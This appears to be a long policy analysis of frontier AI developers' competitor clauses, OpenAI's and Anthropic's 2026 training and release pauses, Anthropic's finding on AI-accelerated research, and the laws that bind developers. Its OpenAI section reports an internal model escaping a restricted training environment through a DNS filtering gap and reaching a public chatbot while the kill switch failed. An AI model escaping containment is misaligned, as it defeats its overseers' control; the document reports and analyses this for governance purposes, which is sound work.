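The comparison also depends on whether the rival can withdraw or fix its existing model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer can safely assume that attackers will keep them. A company that sells access to a closed model can repair its filters, and the risk would then fall unless another developer had published the weights of an equivalent model in the meantime. That release would make a temporary risk permanent, even if it added almost no risk on the day it came out.

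A developer can guard against accumulating risk by setting two limits, one on the risk its own model adds and another on the total added since a fixed date. Under the second limit, however, a company might have to withhold a harmless copy of an open model because earlier releases had already reached the limit. The company would be restricted because of risks that others created, and its restraint would not reduce them. A limit on the total works much better if it also applies to the early releases before their weights are public, which no single company's framework can ensure.

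## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when they detected danger in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each found signs of danger in their own work while capable rivals were close. Both held back some of that work, and neither appears to have cited a competitor clause in its decisions. Competition still affected how they judged their delays and how much evidence they let outsiders see.

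Delaying a release is different from delaying training, though news reports often confuse the two. A developer that delays a release keeps the finished model from customers, but its own staff can still use it, even to help build the next one, whereas delaying training means the more capable model doesn't exist yet. Delaying a release therefore helps mainly against misuse, and does little about a model that might break out of the developer's systems or speed up the developer's research, because those dangers arise before any customer has access.

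| Developer | What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | A break-in by one of its models, and signs that another might be Critical for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model got past the company's internet restrictions |
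| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | More time to improve security and alignment |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | The filters were not yet good enough |

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, according to Axios, after the Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra. Reinforcement learning often gives a model tools and a computer to work on, so stopping that stage makes sense if the worry is what a model might do to other people's systems. Outsiders cannot tell which runs OpenAI stopped or how much of its computing power they used. Two weeks without a side experiment would set OpenAI back far less than two weeks without the main run for its next product.

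On 20 September an internal OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model used its access to reach a public chatbot service. TechSpot also reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed. This failure is arguably more worrying than the gap, because a company that expects to miss some gaps relies on being able to switch the model off.

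OpenAI announced further protections after the pause ended. On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It is unclear which of these protections were in place when work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI may have fixed the particular gap, restarted, and built the rest while training continued. Either competition or confidence in the fix could explain a quick restart.

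In both cases, rivals' carelessness would have been a poor excuse for OpenAI to continue, because it does nothing to contain OpenAI's own models. So the two pauses are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do when the risk is misuse, where its 2025 clause gives it more room to follow a careless rival.

Both pauses were also short. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). On that scale, eleven days would have set OpenAI back somewhat, but it probably would not have lost its position. Neither pause tested whether the company would keep waiting while a competitor overtook it.

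### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

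A shared limit addresses the collective action problem more directly than a competitor clause does, because a company that waited would know that its competitors were waiting too. But the proposal is for an agreement, so it leaves open what OpenAI would do if it reached a limit that a major rival had refused to accept.

Any agreement would also need a way to measure how capable a model is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to the word (strictly, the word fragment) that comes next in the text. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 at one step and 1/8 at the next, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words.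 Better predictors have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

Developers can calculate perplexity automatically and track it during training, long before they know what a model can do in a laboratory or on a computer network. It is also a single number, which is easier to write into an agreement than a judgement about whether a model "meaningfully" helps novices.

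Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious because it applies even if companies obey the limit. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finding software flaws or running experiments without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep increasing its model's dangerous abilities by moving computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had partly paused in August. Perplexity might still serve as one limit alongside tests of what models can do, but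 this would lose much of the simplicity that made it attractive, and companies would have to agree on each test.

Kaplan's company is also one of the competitors that any limit would bind. Laboratories differ in how much they rely on each kind of training, so almost any measure would suit some better than others. His objections are good on the merits, but an agreement would be easier to reach if someone who doesn't sell models chose the measure.

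### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

Anthropic withheld models in its Mythos line earlier in 2026. By 9 November, Claude Mythos 5.2, from the same line, was its newest released model. Withholding a model from the public can limit misuse, but Anthropic spent the autumn assessing a different danger, which came from using its models to build better ones.

The test was the doubling rule, one of two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the 81-fold example and also requires a comparison with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. An expected doubling counts as much as an observed one.

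Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers produce. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double speed must therefore deliver an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grows only threefold that year, algorithms must improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

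Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra labour this would take. In her simple model, algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so if only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar gain of about twelvefold.

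In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2." Anthropic was fairly confident that the faster progress of 2025 had started for reasons other than AI, but believed its models had since become a key factor in sustaining it.

The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

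The public statement was accurate but misleading. The figure was 1.97, and a reader could reasonably have taken "less than a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The figure was 1.5 percent below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any measurement of this kind, so the indicator could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

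In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The threshold is supposed to give warning before the danger becomes acute, so risk could be low in July even though Anthropic had reached or nearly reached it.

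METR had been harsher about the previous report, the February edition. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

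METR also carried out a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, it examined internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself explained much of the difference. On 12 September, in the middle of this period, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

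The estimate had a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever more capable successors. Anthropic could therefore be well short of its threshold or far past it. The central figure still surprised many specialists. Mowshowitz cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

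Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is reasonable if the central estimate is right. But the published evidence doesn't settle the question, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of what its researchers found informative.

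Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. It described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR also stressed that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole.

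The redactions had a legitimate purpose. If Anthropic published which research tasks its models had automated and how, competitors could copy the methods, and the industry might move faster. But the same information would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic should slow down. Rivals can therefore affect a safety decision even when no competitor clause applies, because a company that fears them has a legitimate reason to keep its evidence private.

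METR's involvement partly makes up for this. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, although they give it access to models and computing tokens that it also uses for its own research. Readers who trust METR have more reason to believe in the acceleration than Anthropic's own reports would give them, but they still can't check the reasoning.

### The finding of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and its prospectus contains the clearest public record of how its position changed. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus filed within about two weeks.

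| Filed | What Anthropic wrote about acceleration |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It "may not identify a significant acceleration" until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

In the last version, Anthropic also removed a statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Both statements can be true, because one is about a particular model and the other is about where Anthropic thinks its research is going.

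Relying on expectations was the more cautious choice. Much of the evidence about acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators," as Anthropic wrote in the filing, because a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic, which admitted it had been late before, might have trained another generation of models if it had waited to observe a clear doubling.

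However, forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate, and Anthropic did not say which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so it is unclear what changed between 2 and 10 November. Anthropic may have seen new results, or reconsidered old ones after METR published its reviews on 5 November.

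If the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, which METR thinks plausible, Anthropic took almost four months to make the finding. At double speed, those months would contain nearly eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the company seems to have disclosed the finding first to prospective investors.

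### Which competitor promise applied

Anthropic's threshold is meant to match its definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when the delay promises in Appendix A can apply. The company does not appear to have said which of the scenarios, if any, it thinks it is in. In the 10 November filing, it wrote only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Such evidence would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's remark that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind had also just credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. That doesn't prove that Google had met Anthropic's definition, but it makes it hard to claim clear evidence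 that Google was far from meeting it.

Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a convincing case for safety. In September, one of OpenAI's models escaped from its training environment and, according to TechSpot, the off switch failed. OpenAI has since improved its containment, but Anthropic could hardly have claimed strong evidence about every close rival by November.

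Anthropic was therefore most likely in the situation its policy handles worst, with several companies close together and no proof that all were safe. Neither promise would have required a delay. The finding would still have called for the measures Anthropic plans to take on its own, but none of them requires it to stop training.

Outsiders cannot rule out that Anthropic privately had clear evidence of a lead, which would have required a delay under its policy. That would matter a great deal for judging what it did next, because keeping a promise shows something different from delaying voluntarily. A finding based on future models may not even count, because the scenario in which Anthropic leads requires it to have a highly capable model or be about to have one, and it has given no date for the models it expects.

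### The delays announced on 30 November

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

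Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model, which will presumably delay the model's release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described this as a pause in the release, although the model did not yet exist. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Constantin distinguishes the two decisions and explains that the release pause will last until Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse.

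Each delay deals with a different danger. The release pause keeps new models from the general public until better classifiers are ready, and those classifiers would stop more customers from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. The pause doesn't prevent Anthropic's own researchers from using the new models. Delaying pretraining postpones a more capable successor, so it also affects the risks of theft, misalignment and faster AI research.

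Anthropic kept selling its existing models (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026) but postponed some product launches (IANS, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, 2026). While the pretraining run is delayed, researchers can still improve the methods they will use for it and make existing models more capable through reinforcement learning. A six-week delay in starting the run may therefore delay the resulting abilities by less than six weeks. It is unclear what Anthropic did with the computing power it had set aside for November.

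Amodei's staffing changes suggest that the delay was more than symbolic. In recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Moving people off capabilities work probably slows a company for longer than postponing a single run. The company also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that the security work was real, though outsiders don't know how serious the issues were.

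Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The rule addresses the feedback loop in the November finding, in which each model speeds up work on the next. But two weeks is a small part of a months-long development cycle, and researchers can use the previous model in the meantime. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. The gap between the two figures is consistent with a company that will accept a short delay on its own but wants its rivals bound before it accepts a longer one.

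### Did rivals set the length of the delay?

Amodei did not cite a competitor clause in his announcement, as reported. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Rojas reports that it was meant to hold Anthropic to a "higher standard of safety." The stated condition for ending the delay is Anthropic's own progress on security and alignment, not competitors' actions.

However, rivals clearly affected how large a sacrifice he considered it. Constantin reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a typical lead is three months, six weeks is about half of it. That is a plausible way to measure the sacrifice, but it doesn't measure how long the safety work takes, and Anthropic has not published an estimate of that. Six weeks may be how long the security team needed, or how much time the company thought it could give up.

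In his essay, Amodei also gives a reason why losing the lead might matter for safety. He believes Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top," in which good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. He writes that the effect is stronger for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

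On this view, a delay sets an example that others may copy, but it also reduces the lead that makes Anthropic's example persuasive. Amodei doesn't claim to know exactly how these effects balance, and nobody outside could work it out from what he has published. The theory also gives Anthropic a reason to think that any long delay would be bad for safety, a conclusion that serves its interest in staying ahead of competitors. Still, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, so the two companies were at least competing to appear willing to slow down.

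Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic, replied two days later in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can run its race to the top, and that it encourages others to do both. He doesn't think this is a good bargain, because he considers Anthropic's idea of the top "still woefully inadequate." He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can raise standards from second place. This is a strong reply to the argument for keeping a lead, because it means a longer delay would weaken Anthropic's influence without ending it.

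After reading Anthropic's first prospectus, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from letting outside evaluators in. A month later, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. But Mowshowitz had also noted that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if it failed at this. A delay of weeks is compatible with that plan, but a delay of a year would not be.

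Others had criticised Anthropic before the announcement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and some accused it of pushing the industry towards recursive self-improvement. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Nolan presents the 14-day wait and the proposed legal limit partly as answers to these concerns, though neither comes close to a ban.

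Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, a better reaction than the argument about competitive pressure would suggest. Investors may have thought a six-week delay was too short to matter, or valued a company that looked careful. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially because rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the preceding weekend. Still, the rise makes it hard to count this delay as the long and painful pause that Mowshowitz said would make him admit he was wrong.

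Anthropic has not made public when it decided on the delay. If it decided after 10 November, the finding about its research may well have been the reason, even though Amodei didn't present the delay as a requirement of the policy. If it decided earlier, it already thought its safeguards needed more time while it was telling investors that it had not yet met the threshold. Anthropic also hasn't published the level of security or alignment that would satisfy it in January. If training starts then, outsiders will have trouble telling whether the safeguards were ready or the company had waited as long as it thought its rivals would allow.

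## Laws that bear on competitor clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves in 2026 how long to wait and how much to reveal. Laws in California, New York and the European Union limit that freedom, though none of them mentions competitor clauses. The two state laws mostly require a developer to follow its own framework, so a company whose framework lets it lower its safeguards when a rival has none can lawfully do so. The European rules are stricter because the developer must also conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they include their own competitor exception for the security of model weights.

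### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. The law sets no capability threshold or minimum level of protection, so a developer with weak safeguards could meet this duty by describing them accurately and using them.

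SB 53 lets a developer use the permission in its competitor clause, but makes the clause's conditions legally binding. Suppose company A's filters block 99 percent of dangerous requests. Company B then releases an equally dangerous model with no filters, and A wants to save money by blocking only 60 percent. If A's framework contains a clause like OpenAI's, A may do this as long as it meets the clause's conditions, such as confirming the facts and publicly admitting the change. If A skips the public admission, it has failed to comply with its own framework, which violates SB 53.

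How much legal force a competitor clause has depends on its wording. A court can easily tell whether a company made a public statement, but would struggle to decide whether a change "meaningfully" increased the overall risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework said that its adoption of safeguards "may depend" on other companies, and that sentence would have given California's attorney general almost nothing to enforce.

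Enforcement also depends on which OpenAI document counts as its framework under SB 53. If only the newer Frontier Governance Framework counts, the state cannot enforce the conditions of the clause in the Preparedness Framework. But SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which arguably covers both documents. In that case, a reduction that the clause allowed could still be unlawful if it violated the Frontier Governance Framework.

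A company without a competitor clause can change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval, and the law doesn't specify what makes a justification good enough, so it could probably just say that a rival has no filters. It could even lower its own filters first and publish the explanation four weeks later. The public would still learn of the new policy, which OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee when OpenAI takes rivals into account in an ordinary release decision.

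By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Readers might notice weaker safeguards in these summaries, although the developer need not mention competitors. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety, which could include the name of the less careful competitor. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

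Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Even the smallest company fully covered by the law earns more than that in a day, so the penalty would do little to deter a developer that would otherwise fall months behind a competitor. Because the law penalizes companies for breaking even modest promises, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

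Two other provisions may have more effect. A developer must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to remain safer than its rival could be liable even if its framework never required the comparison. The law also protects employees responsible for handling safety incidents who report violations to the attorney general. Such an employee might be the only person able to reveal that the company never properly tested the rival's model.

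The part of SB 53 that comes closest to rejecting marginal risk is its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. It excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model," such as a textbook. A developer therefore can't exclude a biological danger because another company's model provides the same information, as Meta's 2025 framework might have allowed. The exclusion might still apply if somebody posted that model's answers on an ordinary website. The definition determines only which risks a developer must address, and the developer decides how strong the safeguards should be.

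SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so a victim could still sue for negligence. Common practice in an industry is evidence in such a case but doesn't settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts have barely begun to apply negligence law to AI models, but a developer would be unwise to assume that it is excused for lacking filters because a rival lacks them too.

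Under California's law, a rival that trains a frontier model but has revenue below $500 million only has to publish basic transparency reports, not a safety framework. Its model could still trigger a larger company's competitor clause. The state's lawmakers acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks later, and they required the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of the models and companies covered.

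### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly set a minimum standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025). A developer could have argued that a small addition to an existing danger was reasonable, but a court would have made the final decision.

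The final law does not include that ban. The governor signed the original bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's. A large developer must publish a framework, comply with it, and publish and justify material changes within 30 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as California's does, including the wording that stops a rival's model from counting as a public source.

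So here too, a developer may follow a competitor clause in its framework, must meet the clause's conditions, and can add a clause later if it explains why. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. A developer may therefore have to explain how it would determine that a rival lacked safeguards, which OpenAI has not explained.

New York's penalties are slightly higher than California's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original figures as $10 million and $30 million. The amended law also preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a harm. A company whose model helped an attacker could use this argument to blame a rival whose model also helped, but it would not be a defence against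 a charge that the company ignored its own framework.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and may consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to notify it whenever they reduce a safeguard because of a competitor. Such a rule could also cover reductions that OpenAI makes because of baseline risk, but it would still only require disclosure.

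### The EU code and acceptable risk

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks that arise from these models' capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission has said that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, while a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

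A signatory first identifies the risks that its model could pose, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and leaves a safety margin in case tests are weak or attackers defeat the safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add protection, reassess the model and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

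The code's test goes well beyond the American laws, because a developer can't avoid it by writing a permissive framework. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, and the code gives no figure for it.

A signatory may consider other companies' models as evidence in the decision. The code lists market analyses of rival models' capabilities among the ways to gather information, and a signatory must take the information it gathers into account. A developer might then argue that its unfiltered model poses an acceptable risk because attackers already have an equivalent one. The code doesn't clearly forbid this argument. Its description of weapons risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", so a company could claim that a rival had already lowered them.

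The better reading of the code is that a rival's carelessness is not a sufficient excuse. The code requires the risk "stemming from the model" to be acceptable, and a model's capabilities, which define its tier, don't shrink when a competitor releases something similar. Signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and letting careless companies cite one another as an excuse would defeat that purpose. The developer must justify its decision in detail to the EU's AI Office, which can disagree.

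The code reverses the logic of a competitor clause in two ways, since what happens at another company can be a reason for more caution. Signatories accept that suitable protection will often mean at least the state of the art, so a rival's better safety method can raise the standard they must all meet. A developer must also reassess its framework if a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, including another company's, suggests that its own model is unsafe.

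A model is exempt from all the code's security commitments if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. Suppose developer A keeps its model's weights private and developer B publishes the weights of a more capable model. A may then stop protecting its weights to the code's standard, without having to announce the change or remain more protective than B.

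This exemption is defensible for theft. But the code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means inferior at everything or only overall, and A's model might be weaker overall but better at biology. The exempted commitment also includes measures to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems, and B's release doesn't change that danger. A would still have to judge the risk of losing control acceptable under the code's general test, which should catch a serious case.

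The provisions on "similarly safe or safer" models are much narrower than a competitor exception, although they look like one. When a developer's new model closely resembles one already judged safe, the developer can skip testing by independent outsiders and needn't give outside researchers free access after release. It may not have to publish summaries of its framework and model report either, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

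The older model must have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the code was published in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risk is unacceptable. A dangerous model from a careless rival would not qualify. The developer must also know the older model well. The code assumes this for the developer's own models and for models on which the developer has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A developer could hardly have all of that for a rival's closed model.

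The new model must then score no higher than the older model on any relevant benchmark, allowing for a negligible error, and must not create a materially different threat. If the older model later loses its safe status, the developer has six months to find another comparison or do the work it skipped. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause". It could cover many models, but it reduces only testing and publicity, and developers must still keep risk acceptable. Its main weakness is that developers may disregard small increases in capability, which could add up over several releases.

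### Whether antitrust law stops rivals from agreeing

Developers would have less need for competitor clauses if they could agree on common safeguards. Antitrust law, which protects competition between companies, probably allows them to agree on most safeguards but makes an agreement to delay much riskier.

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others. If two developers agreed to run the same biology tests, or to require two people to approve any access to model weights, they would still compete on price, quality and speed. Courts would probably allow such an agreement unless the developers used it to keep out a third company. An agreement not to release their next models before March would be closer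 to limiting output.

An agreement among developers to pause may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because it treated competition itself as the problem. Developers who agreed to pause because racing is dangerous would be making much the same argument. They would have a better case if they agreed not to sell any model until it passed a particular safety test, since that resembles an ordinary product standard and a company that passed early could release early.

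European law is similar, and expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", with an exemption for those whose benefits to consumers outweigh the harm. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the scheme. An agreed safety standard can become a maximum as well as a minimum, and AI developers could be tempted to use one in the same way.

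Companies can lower the legal risk by lobbying together for a law that requires a delay. American law allows competitors to do this, and a company that obeys the resulting law isn't conspiring with anyone. Companies can also ask the US Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement, but a favourable answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement between AI developers to slow down.

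Competitor clauses have an advantage under antitrust law because a company that announces its own policy has not made an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals can move several companies in the same direction without a contract. OpenAI's November proposal for shared limits would need careful drafting or government help. Antitrust law is therefore a fair reason for a developer to avoid a private pact on delays, but a poor reason to refuse to install filters until others do, because any company can install filters alone.

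### Proposals that would bind every developer

A legal minimum would remove much of the case for competitor clauses, because developers could stop worrying that rivals would go below it. Of the main American proposals in late 2026, only Amodei's principles would clearly limit how fast all developers move.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Internal controls and independent checks, but no set level of protection |
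| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July, not enacted | Mainly disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October, due for revision | Outside evaluation, and a court order to block a model in an emergency |
| Amodei's principles | An outline for legislation | Assessments and testing, plus limits on the pace of development |

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.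 These meetings could eventually produce a minimum standard, but the accord does not exempt them from antitrust law.

The auditors could make competitor clauses more trustworthy by checking whether a company had met its own conditions. But they would examine whether controls work as intended, so a company that had deliberately set its controls low might pass. The accord imposes no new legal duties, and no Chinese developer signed it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei said it was only "a start".

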